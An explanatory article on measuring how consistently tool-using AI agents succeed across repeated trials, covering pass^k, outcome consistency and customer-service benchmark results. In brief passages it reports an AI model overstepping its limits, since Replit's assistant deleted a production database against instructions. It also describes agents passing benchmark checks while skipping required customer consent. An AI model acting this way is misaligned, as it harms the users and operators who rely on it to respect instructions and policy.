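# Consistency of tool-using reasoning agents across repeated trials

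## Agents, tasks and repeated trials

A tool-using agent is a language model that works through a task by calling other software, reading the output, and using it to choose the next step. Companies use these agents to repair code, look things up and answer customers. An agent may rebook a traveller correctly once and later get the same request wrong, even with the same instructions and records. Consistency is the extent to which an agent's successes and failures repeat when it attempts the same task again. Researchers measure it by running each task several times and counting the successes.

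### Agents and reasoning models

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build an answer. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in another program, the scaffold, which puts instructions and a list of tools at the top of the text. Tools are functions that the model can call by writing their name and arguments in an agreed format, for example to look up a booking by its code or cancel it. When the model writes a call, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it finishes or reaches a limit on steps. In Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent evaluation tests the model and the scaffold together. Putting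 the same model into two different scaffolds therefore makes two agents, and one may be more consistent than the other.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a chain of thought before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is ordinary text, usually hidden from the customer, in which the model can list options, check a rule and drop a bad plan before it calls a tool.

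Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to a reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished attempt succeeded. The developer chooses a task with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass certain tests, and the model generates a batch of attempts, called rollouts. A checker gives each rollout a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction (R − b)∇log π_θ, where π_θ is the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote in that rollout and b is a baseline, often the batch's average reward. If six of eight rollouts succeed, b is 0.75, so each success has a weight of +0.25 and each failure a weight of −0.75. The update shifts probability toward the choices made in successful rollouts and away from those made in failed ones. Every token in a rollout gets the same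 weight, so the update also reinforces careless steps in rollouts that succeed. Over many tasks, this procedure raises the average reward, which here is the average success rate.

### An airline customer with a basic-economy ticket

Much of the research on consistency uses simulated customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with automatic scoring) built around two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. In one airline example, a customer wants to change a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest fare class.

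The airline is a database. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor that keeps the same airline, it holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A customer record might describe a Mia Li of Austin, Texas, with her date of birth, a Visa card and a certificate worth $100. A flight record lists the free seats and the price in each cabin, for instance $87 in basic economy, $122 in economy and $471 in business. The agent can access these records only through tools. In *τ²-Bench*, six of the tools read from the database and six write to it.

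Before the conversation starts, the scaffold gives the agent a policy document containing the business's written rules. A few of the airline's rules apply to this case. Nobody may change the flights on a basic-economy reservation. On more expensive fares, customers may change flights but not their destination. Customers may cancel a reservation on any fare within 24 hours of booking. Before the agent writes anything to the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. The tool that changes flights does not enforce the basic-economy rule, so an agent that calls it on a basic-economy reservation will make the forbidden change and fail the task.

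A second language model plays the customer. This simulated user works from a short instruction that describes who the customer is, what they want and which alternatives they would accept. The agent never sees the instruction and has to ask what the customer wants. The simulated user never sees the policy or the database, so it learns the airline's rules only if the agent explains them.

In the dialogue that Yao and colleagues print, the agent looks up the reservation and finds that the customer booked a basic economy fare 21 hours earlier. That fare cannot be changed, but for three more hours the customer can cancel the reservation and buy the wanted flight as a new booking. The agent refuses the change, proposes the cancellation and carries it out. The printed example ends there, but in a complete trial the agent would also search for the new flight, give the price, arrange payment and get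 the customer's explicit agreement again.

When the conversation ends, a program runs the final-state check, which compares the database as the agent left it with the database that the correct actions would have produced. The trial passes only if the two match. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain a particular piece of information. There is no partial credit, so an agent that books the right flight on the wrong credit card fails. This comparison can work because the benchmark's designers tried to write each hidden instruction so that the policy allows only one correct ending. An agent may say that it has booked the flight, but as Anthropic explains, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

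The check can fail a valid solution that is missing from its answer key. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a related task in τ²-bench, in which another basic-economy customer wants to fly two days later and the answer key calls for a refusal. Anthropic printed the chain of thought of its model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model notes that it cannot modify the flights, finds that even a basic-economy ticket can move to a higher cabin, and concludes that it can upgrade the ticket first and change the flights afterwards. The customer pays more and travels on the day he wanted. The check scored this as a failure because the designers had not foreseen the solution. An agent that found the upgrade in one trial and refused in the next would look inconsistent on this task, although it had kept to the letter of the policy both times.

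Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore tested their own agents only on the other 26. A wrong answer key can cause a sound agent to fail a task on every trial, which makes its results consistent for reasons unrelated to the agent.

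### Why a second trial comes out differently

A task is a fixed problem with a fixed starting state, and a trial is one complete attempt at it. For each trial, the test program restores the database, supplies the same policy document and gives the simulated user the same hidden instruction. The conversation still varies because the agent and the simulated user are both language models whose outputs are sampled.

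The temperature, T, controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, the program draws that token with probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). At T = 1 the program follows the model's own probabilities. As T falls towards 0, the token with the highest score takes nearly all the probability, and at T = 0 the program always picks it. Yao and colleagues set T to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user. The user therefore words the request differently in each trial, so the agent responds to different text even though it always picks its highest-scoring token.

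Setting the temperature to zero does not make an agent's runs fully repeatable either. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever they could, and they attribute the remaining differences between runs to the servers' arithmetic and scheduling. They note that reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the chain of thought is sampled at the provider's default. A later section covers how much each of these sources contributes.

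Most of this variation is harmless, since there are many good ways to ask for a booking code. Barres and colleagues describe the state of a trial as the contents of the databases together with the history of every message and tool call so far. Two trials of one task begin with identical databases and no history. The histories diverge within a sentence or two, but the trouble starts when the databases diverge. This happens only when the agent makes a write call in one trial that it does not make in the other, or makes it with different arguments.

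Suppose the basic-economy customer mentions in one trial that they booked the ticket only yesterday. This leads the agent to the 24-hour rule, and it cancels the ticket and makes a new booking. In another trial, the simulated user leaves this out. The agent reads the fare class, correctly explains that it cannot change the ticket, and never asks whether the customer would accept a cancellation and a new purchase instead. The simulated user has not seen the policy and cannot know that this option exists, so it thanks the agent and ends the conversation. The trial fails, although neither side said anything false, because the database is unchanged and the answer key contains a cancelled reservation.

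An agent can also do damage by acting too soon. In the retail half of τ-bench, the policy lets the agent call the exchange tool only once per order, so it has to collect every item the customer wants to swap before making the call. If it exchanges the first item immediately and the customer then mentions another, it can no longer complete the request. Asking whether the customer wants to exchange anything else in the order would prevent this. Yao and colleagues include a retail trial that failed this way.

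Agents change the state of their environment as they work, and Anthropic warns that their mistakes can spread and compound. For example, if an agent must make ten correct choices in a conversation, and makes each one correctly 98% of the time independently of the earlier ones, the whole conversation succeeds with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent (a model that has misread a rule will probably keep misreading it) and some mistakes can still be corrected. But it shows how an agent that is almost always right at each step can still fail a noticeable share of its trials.

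### Work that allows retries and work that does not

How much consistency matters depends on what happens to a failed attempt. A programmer who wants a fault fixed can have an agent try ten times on separate copies of the code, run the tests on each and keep a version that passes. The other nine attempts use some computing time. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 the take-home exam it sets for performance engineering applicants. The result it published for the two-hour limit was selected from several attempts. For this kind of work, the useful measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k.

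An airline customer has one conversation with the agent, which has, in the words of Yao and colleagues, "one chance to serve the user". Its tool calls change a real reservation, which cannot be copied for extra attempts. The airline also could not easily run ten conversations in private and pick the best, because the customer would have to take part in all ten. The final-state check exists only inside the benchmark, where somebody has worked out the correct outcome in advance. The more informative measure here is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which the next section defines fully.

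If each customer has a single conversation, the average success rate of a single trial gives the share of customers whom the agent serves well. Measuring success over k trials in a row helps show whether the agent handles a given kind of request dependably, which matters to an airline that receives the same request from many people. An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two has the same average as one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. The airline could send the first agent's two failing kinds of request to human staff and leave the rest to the agent. It couldn't do this with the second agent, because any conversation might go wrong. Inconsistency also raises a question of fairness between customers, and Rabanser and colleagues observe that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust.

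They distinguish agents by whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. With most coding assistants, the reviewer catches the failures, which they think helps explain why these assistants spread widely despite being unreliable. When the agent's output is the final action, as with a customer-service chatbot, each failure affects someone. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

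The type of job does not determine whether an agent can retry, however. A customer-service agent that only drafts replies for an employee to approve can do so. A coding agent with access to live systems may not be able to. Rabanser and colleagues cite the assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Even for ordinary programming, Anthropic says it is often most interested in the first try. This is reasonable, because ten attempts help only if tests can tell the good ones from the bad. Without such tests, a person has to read all ten.

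## How every-attempt success is measured

### Three averages over repeated trials

An agent's probability p of passing a task in one trial varies by task. It might pass a simple refund nearly every time and a complicated rebooking one time in three. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k with τ-bench, define it as the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. For one task, that chance is p^k. The older measure, pass@k, uses the chance that at least one of the k trials succeeds, which for one task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k = 1, both formulas give p, and averaging p across tasks gives pass^1, the ordinary success rate.

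For a task with p = 0.9, pass@3 is 99.9% and pass^3 is 72.9%, and the gap widens as k grows. Over a whole benchmark, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can solve at all, while pass^k falls towards the share it never fails.

Both formulas assume that trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The test program has to ensure this. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as insurance claims and staff IT requests, with 20 trials per task. They ran each trial in its own isolated session, because sharing database rows or cached results between trials would make the repeated-trial figures unreliable. They also counted API errors and crashes as failed trials. This is defensible, but it matters more as k rises. If a service broke down in 1% of trials, that alone would limit pass^20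 to about 82%.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of trials

Nobody can observe p directly, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate of p is c/n, and the obvious estimate of p^k is then (c/n)^k, the plug-in estimate. It runs high. Yao and colleagues use these formulas instead:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

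Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The ratio in the first formula is the share of all possible groups of k trials, drawn from the n trials, that contain only successes. Each group has probability p^k of being all successes, so the expected value of the share is also p^k. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment it averages out to the true value.

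Suppose an agent passes a task in 18 of 20 trials and k is 8. A random group of eight trials excludes the first failure with probability 12/20 and, given that, the second with probability 11/19, so the chance that all eight are passes is 0.35. The plug-in estimate, which uses the observed pass rate of 0.9, is 0.9^8, or 0.43.

The plug-in estimate tends to be too high because c varies by chance, and when the observed success rate is raised to the eighth power, an overestimate of p raises the result more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If p is 0.9, the agent will sometimes pass 19 of the 20 trials and sometimes 17. With 19 successes the plug-in estimate is 0.66, which is 0.23 too high. With 17 it is 0.27, which is 0.16 too low. Over all possible counts, the plug-in estimate averages 0.49, while the true value is 0.43. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate tends to be too low. If an agent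 passes 2 of 20 trials, the plug-in estimate of pass@8 is 0.57 and the unbiased estimate is 0.65.

Li and colleagues know of this bias but use the plug-in estimate for pass^k anyway because they wanted a figure that still separates models on hard tasks. The unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so at k = 20 it treats a task passed in 19 of 20 trials the same as one passed once. The plug-in estimate, however, can exceed the share of tasks a model passed in every trial. Grok-4.3 failed each of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 trials, yet its pass^20 in their table is 0.72%. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks (13.4%) in all 20 trials, and its pass^20 in the table is 17.60%. Their pass@20 is the share of tasks with at least one success, which is the unbiased figure, so the table somewhat understates the gap between the two measures.

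The table also seems inconsistent. Claude Opus 5's printed pass^20 is 47.53%, exactly the share of tasks it passed in every trial (241 of 507). It also passed 160 other tasks in some trials but not all, which would normally raise a plug-in estimate above that figure. Choosing a k well below n avoids most of this problem. With 20 trials and k = 8, the unbiased estimate gives a nonzero score to any task with at least eight successes.

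### Why the average success rate cannot predict pass^k

Two agents could both have a pass^1 of 60%. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass^8 and pass@8 are also 60%. Agent B has an independent 60% chance of solving each task on every trial, so its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%, and its pass@8 is 99.9%.

Real agents fall between them. A hypothetical agent C that succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% on the other half also averages 60%. Its pass^8 is 21.5%, nearly all of which comes from the easier half.

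pass^k is at least (pass^1)^k and at most pass^1. The upper limit holds because p^k is never larger than p. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality, because the curve p^k bends upwards and so its average over tasks is at least its value at the average p. With k = 2, the mean of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of p across tasks, which for agent C is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Agent B is at the lower limit because all its tasks are equally hard, and agent A is at the upper limit because p is either 0 or 1 on each of its tasks.

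On τ-bench's retail tasks, gpt-4o had a pass^1 of 61.2% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612^8). Its success rate must therefore have varied widely between tasks, and much of its average came from tasks it solved almost every time.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) writes that pass^k equals (pass^1)^k when trials are independent, and attributes departures from this to coupling between runs. The equation holds for a single task, which is how he defines the measure. It fails for an average over tasks, even when trials are independent, because some tasks are harder than others. With independent trials, the true average pass^2 cannot be below the square of the true average pass^1, but estimates from two trials per task can be. On travel bookings, Gupta's agent had a pass^1 of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75.0%, which is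 below the square of 87.5% (76.6%).

### Separating consistency from ability

A higher pass^k can mean that an agent is more capable, more consistent, or both. An agent that solves each task 95% of the time has a pass^8 of 66%, higher than agent A's 60%, even though it is less consistent than agent A, which always gets the same result on a given task.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. Their outcome consistency is the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², with p estimated as the share of successes in K trials. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0.

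| Agent | Success rate by task | pass^1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| B | 60% on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% | 0.04 |
| C | 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 97.1% | 21.5% | 0.40 |
| D | 95% on every task | 95% | 100% | 66.3% | 0.81 |
| E | 0% on every task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

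Agent E fails every attempt and has a perfect outcome consistency score. The measure is intended to work this way, so the score is useful only alongside a success rate.

Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2), so it depends only on how much an agent's success rate drops when it has to succeed twice instead of once. Two trials of a task have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on that task, and outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the average of that probability across tasks. Anyone with unbiased estimates of pass^1 and pass^2 can compute it without further trials.

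The published formula also gives scores that are too high when there are few trials. Rabanser and colleagues use five trials per task and, as they note, the biased form of the sample variance. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task should score 0 on it, but with five trials it will sometimes pass four or five by luck, so its expected score is 0.20. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge a calculation mistake in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from different versions may not agree.

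Outcome consistency is also not fully separate from ability. By the same inequality as before, it cannot be lower than (2 × pass^1 − 1)². An agent with a 95% success rate scores at least 0.81 however its failures are distributed, while an agent at 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing agents with similar success rates.

### Variation in route and in cost

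Two successful trials can still differ in the actions the agent took. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as trajectory consistency, in two versions. The first compares the proportions of each action type between every pair of trials, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Each version averages over all pairs and subtracts the average from 1.

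Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, looks up the reservation, cancels it and books a new flight. In a second trial it looks up the reservation before the customer, then cancels and books as before. The proportions of each action are identical, so the first version gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four actions, so the second version gives 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.

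Resource consistency measures how similar resource use is across trials of the same task. For each resource, such as money, time or number of API calls, the measure divides the standard deviation over the trials by the mean. The score is exp(−v), where v is the average of these ratios. It is 1 if resource use is identical in every trial and 0.37 if the standard deviations equal the means. Only successful trials count, so that giving up early isn't mistaken for efficiency. As an example of the inconsistency the measure should detect, Rabanser and colleagues describe a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request.

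Their overall consistency score weights outcome, trajectory and resource consistency equally, so an agent could raise its score by making its trajectories and resource use more uniform, even if its outcomes stayed just as erratic.

### Which measure makes the better target

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be a goal in its own right. They accept that an agent that never fails is always consistent and needs no separate test, but current agents are far from that point. Of two agents with equal success rates, the one whose failures stay on a fixed set of tasks is easier to debug and to deploy safely.

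Others treat repeated success itself as the goal. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate a desktop computer, defines reliability as the probability that all executions of a task succeed. Agent E scores 0 on this definition, as most customers would want. By contrast, a developer who optimised for outcome consistency alone could raise an agent's score by making it give up on every task that it sometimes fails, and agent B would go from 0.04 to 1 if it refused all tasks.

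Of the two measures, pass^k is safer to optimise, because it rises only when the agent succeeds more often on some task. Outcome consistency is better for diagnosis, because it shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated in the same tasks. The identity above makes it easy to report both.

Another objection is that variation in an agent's trajectory does no harm if the agent still reaches the right result. Rabanser and colleagues concede much of this. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be a poor one, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. They suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score where that flexibility is valuable. The main benchmarks are designed in line with the objection. Li and colleagues, for example, grade the final records and removed tasks whose checks depended on a particular sequence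 of tool calls.

The route can still matter when two trials end with the same database. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass τ-bench's final-state check after breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent. But trajectory consistency is a poor way to find such cases, because it penalises harmless changes of order and gives a perfect score to an agent that skips the consent every time. Checking directly for the broken rule works better, and Rabanser and colleagues do that with a separate measure of compliance. Their stronger argument for uniform routes is that auditors can more easily review an agent that works the same way each time, and programmers can more easily undo its changes.

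### How many trials, and which k

The unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k trials per task. With exactly k trials it is crude, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. For a task with p = 0.9, the standard error of the pass^8 estimate is 0.50 with eight trials and 0.28 with 20. Averaging over many tasks reduces both errors, but a benchmark with 26 or 50 tasks does not reduce them very far.

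For pass^1, extra trials help less. Li and colleagues split the variance of a benchmark average into two parts, the differences between tasks and the random variation between trials of the same task, and divide their sum by the number of tasks. More trials reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both. For agent C on 100 tasks, the standard error of pass^1 is 3.7 percentage points with three trials per task and 3.1 with 20, and it would be 3.0 even with unlimited trials. A researcher with a fixed budget who wants only the average success rate should therefore add tasks, while one who wants pass^8 or the success rate of a single task needs repeated trials.

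Yao and colleagues used both approaches. They ran at least three trials per task for their main comparison of models. They also ran gpt-4-turbo more than 40 times on each shop task and inspected the tasks with low or zero success rates to find faulty ones.

A pass^k score means very little unless k is reported. Published work uses values of k from 2 to 32, and the same agent can look nearly dependable at k = 2 and very unreliable at k = 32. The table gives the largest k used in each of four works and the score at that k for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task.

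| Work | Trials per task | Largest k | Score of the 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 2 | 2 | 81% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 3, and 10 in one comparison | 10 | 35% |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 12% |
| Yao and colleagues | at least 3, and more for the curves over k | 32 | 3% |

No single value of k is correct. A small k requires few trials and separates weak agents well. A large k separates strong agents, whose scores at k = 2 would all be near 100%, but it makes weak agents' scores indistinguishable from zero. Readers also need to know n and the estimator, because at k = 20 the plug-in and unbiased estimates can differ by several points.

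### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents, or two versions of one agent, attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, which are the main source of error in an average. It also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. If a new version starts passing ten tasks and stops passing ten others, pass^k stays the same even though the results changed on twenty tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues add two paired tests to pass^k for this reason.

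McNemar's test uses only whether the agent solved each task in all n trials. Let b be the number of tasks that only the new version solved in every trial, and c the number that only the old version did (here c is no longer the count of successes). The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If b is 15 and c is 5, the statistic is 5.0 and the improvement is significant. If b is 30 and c is 20, the net gain is still ten tasks, but the statistic is only 2.0 and chance could easily explain the result.

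When n is small, chance changes the classification of many tasks. An agent with p = 0.9 on a task passes all three of three trials 73% of the time, so two evaluations of the same agent will classify about 40% of such tasks differently. These chance changes tend to balance out, and the statistical test measures whether the changes are unbalanced.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses success counts, so it can detect an improvement from one success to two in three attempts. It takes the change in count for each task, drops the tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change and adds up the ranks of the improvements. Suppose five tasks changed, by +1, +1, +1, +2 and −1. The four changes of size 1 occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average rank of 2.5, and the change of +2 gets rank 5. The ranks of the improvements add up to 12.5 out of a possible 15. Five tasks are too few for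 a firm conclusion, but the same pattern over a few hundred would be convincing.

Testing the number of tasks solved in every trial can give a different result from testing the number of successes per task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the model Kimi 2.5 clearer instructions, the number of tasks it solved in all three trials rose by nine, which was not statistically significant. Its average number of successes per task rose by 0.14, which was significant.

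They describe the Wilcoxon test as detecting improvements in consistency, which is correct under their definition of reliability. Under the definition used by Rabanser and colleagues, a task that goes from one success in three to two is equally consistent before and after, since (2p − 1)² is 1/9 in both cases, and a task that goes from none to one becomes less consistent. The average change in the success count is n times the change in pass^1, so the gain for Kimi 2.5 shows that the model succeeded more often, not that its results became more repeatable.

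## Repeated-trial results on customer-service benchmarks

### The first scores, 2024 and 2025

Yao and colleagues published the first pass^k scores with τ-bench in June 2024. They tested 12 models on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. OpenAI's gpt-4o did best, passing 61.2% of single trials on shop tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on shop tasks was just under 25%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed 44.2% of single trials on shop tasks and 34.7% on airline tasks, and gpt-3.5-turbo passed 20.0% and 10.8%. None of the 12 was a reasoning model, because OpenAI did not release the first of its own, o1, until that September.

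A year later, Barres and colleagues ran four models four times on each task of τ²-bench. They had tried to remove errors from the retail and airline tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. They also added a telecom company whose simulated customers have their own phones. If a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent can look up the account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through the fix.

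GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, passed 74% of single trials in the shop, 56% in the airline and 34% in telecom. In telecom, the reasoning model o4-mini passed 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Part of the difficulty came from the conversation. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself, the single-trial pass rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini.

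Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pass^1 in the telecom and airline domains, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k grew. Since the averages were similar, the slower fall in airline means that success rates varied more between tasks there. More of the airline tasks must have been ones that the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed, while it passed more of the telecom tasks on some trials and failed them on others.

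### Twenty trials per task

Li and colleagues ran many more trials in 2026, 10,140 for each of their 18 models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm, all of them fictional. The policy documents range from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the hotel company. A correct solution takes 4.4 actions on average in the shop and 8.8 in the hotel company. In a typical help-desk task, an employee asks for access to an application, and the agent must check the person's role, current access and approvals before granting it. The benchmark checks the final state in every task, and in 30 of the 507 tasks a language model also judges the agent's last message.

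The table shows how many of the 507 tasks each of eight models passed in all 20 trials, in only some, and in none. The paper's pass^20 figures are inconsistent, so these counts are a safer basis for comparison.

| Model | pass^1 | Passed in all 20 | Passed in some | Passed in none | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 0.63 |
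| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 | 0.53 |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 4 | 308 | 195 | 0.65 |

Li and colleagues do not report outcome consistency, but it can be approximated from their standard errors and confidence intervals. For Astra, the standard error of pass^1 is 2.03 points over 507 tasks, so the variance of the success rate across tasks is 0.0203² × 507, or 0.209. Adding the square of pass^1 (0.583² = 0.340) gives a pass^2 of about 0.549. Outcome consistency is then 1 − 4 × (0.583 − 0.549), or about 0.86.

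OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi-K3 are the clearest example of models with similar average success but very different consistency. Their pass^1 scores are 58.3% and 57.4%, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. On 378 tasks, three quarters of the benchmark, Astra either succeeded in all 20 trials or failed in all 20. Kimi-K3 was that consistent on only 99 tasks, and it can do nearly every task some of the time.

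Whether Kimi-K3 or Astra is preferable depends on whether the work allows retries. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, while Astra passed only 360, so Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 tasks that Astra never solved in 20 attempts. A faulty answer key cannot explain these failures, because Kimi-K3 passed the same check. Kimi-K3 also failed at least once on at least 163 tasks that Astra passed every time. A company could test Astra and send the requests it fails to human staff, but the same test of Kimi-K3 would leave the outcome of four in five requests uncertain.

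An agent can pass all 20 trials of a task and still fail it occasionally. Some of Astra's 231 tasks probably have a failure rate of a few percent, which a company serving thousands of customers would notice.

Newer models are not always more consistent. In order of release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 44 tasks in every trial (pass^1 of 46%), GPT-5.4 passed 128 (65%), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82 (62%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 231 (58%). Astra passed almost twice as many tasks in every trial as GPT-5.4, despite its lower pass^1 score. Claude Opus 5 is the only model in the table that ranks near the top on both measures.

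OpenAI's o3-pro, a reasoning model from 2025, is the oldest model in the table. Its outcome consistency of 0.65 is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, but only because it fails so often. It passed four tasks every time, and on the 308 tasks where its results varied, it succeeded in about 30% of trials.

Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B have nearly the same outcome consistency, although Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many.

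### How far the settings could explain the differences

Li and colleagues ran the models they accessed through an online service at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons, and capped each response at 4,096 tokens. OpenAI counts the hidden chain of thought towards this limit, so a model that reasons at length over a difficult step could run out of tokens before it writes its tool call. If this happened every time on the same task, the task would look like one the model cannot do. This could explain some of Astra's 147 failures. A higher cap or more reasoning effort might change the counts, and perhaps the order of the models.

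Counting API errors as failed trials may also lower the figures in the "passed in all 20" column, although Li and colleagues reduced this effect by retrying requests up to five times after certain server errors.

A model could also look highly consistent only because the provider's server returns the same text every time, which would not make the model dependable. Li and colleagues found signs of this when they ran eight of their models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, with five attempts at each problem. Claude Opus 4.6 returned five character-for-character identical programs on 122 of the problems, though Li and colleagues warn that they could not verify its settings. The paper also prints two conflicting sets of this model's Thinkingbox-Bench scores by business, so the table leaves the model out.

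This explanation does not seem to fit Astra. OpenAI's models gave five identical programs on at most 16 of the 164 problems, so Astra's code varied between attempts on most problems. It still solved 94.5% of the problems in all five attempts, against a pass^1 of 94.8%. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same pass^1, 93.9%, but solved only 88.4% in all five. Astra was therefore more consistent than GPT-5.4 on short coding problems as well as on long service conversations, which suggests that the difference comes from the models rather than from one benchmark. The evidence is not conclusive, because Li and colleagues used different deployments of OpenAI's models in the two experiments.

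The results also depend on the type of business. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of trials in the shop and 50% in the hotel company. Kimi-K3 passed 82% in the shop and 41% at the bank's help desk. Averaged over 14 models, pass rates were highest in the shop, at 59%, and lowest in car insurance, at 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models may know standard shopping procedures better. Results from τ-bench's shop may therefore overstate how well an agent would do for an insurer.

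### A benchmark with a different definition of success

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the bank Capital One, tested 12 models on conversations in which a simulated customer books flights, hotels, restaurants and similar services, often several in one conversation. It reports pass@3 and pass^3.

Their test of success covers the agent's tool calls as well as the final records. The agent must make every call in a reference solution with the same arguments, and must obtain every output that those calls produce. This is stricter than a final-state check, because an agent fails if it finds the right hotel by a different search. It is also looser, because extra calls are not penalized, even if one makes an unwanted booking. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of τ-bench or Thinkingbox-Bench.

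The pass@3 and pass^3 scores can still show how consistent the models are relative to one another. For a task with success probability p, the difference between pass@3 and pass^3 is 1 − (1 − p)³ − p³, which simplifies to 3p(1 − p), the chance that three trials do not all end the same way. Outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, so it equals 1 minus four thirds of the average difference. The last column of the table uses this formula.

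| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 61.3% | 41.1% | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.1% | 29.3% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 34.3% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.6% | 8.6% | 0.63 |

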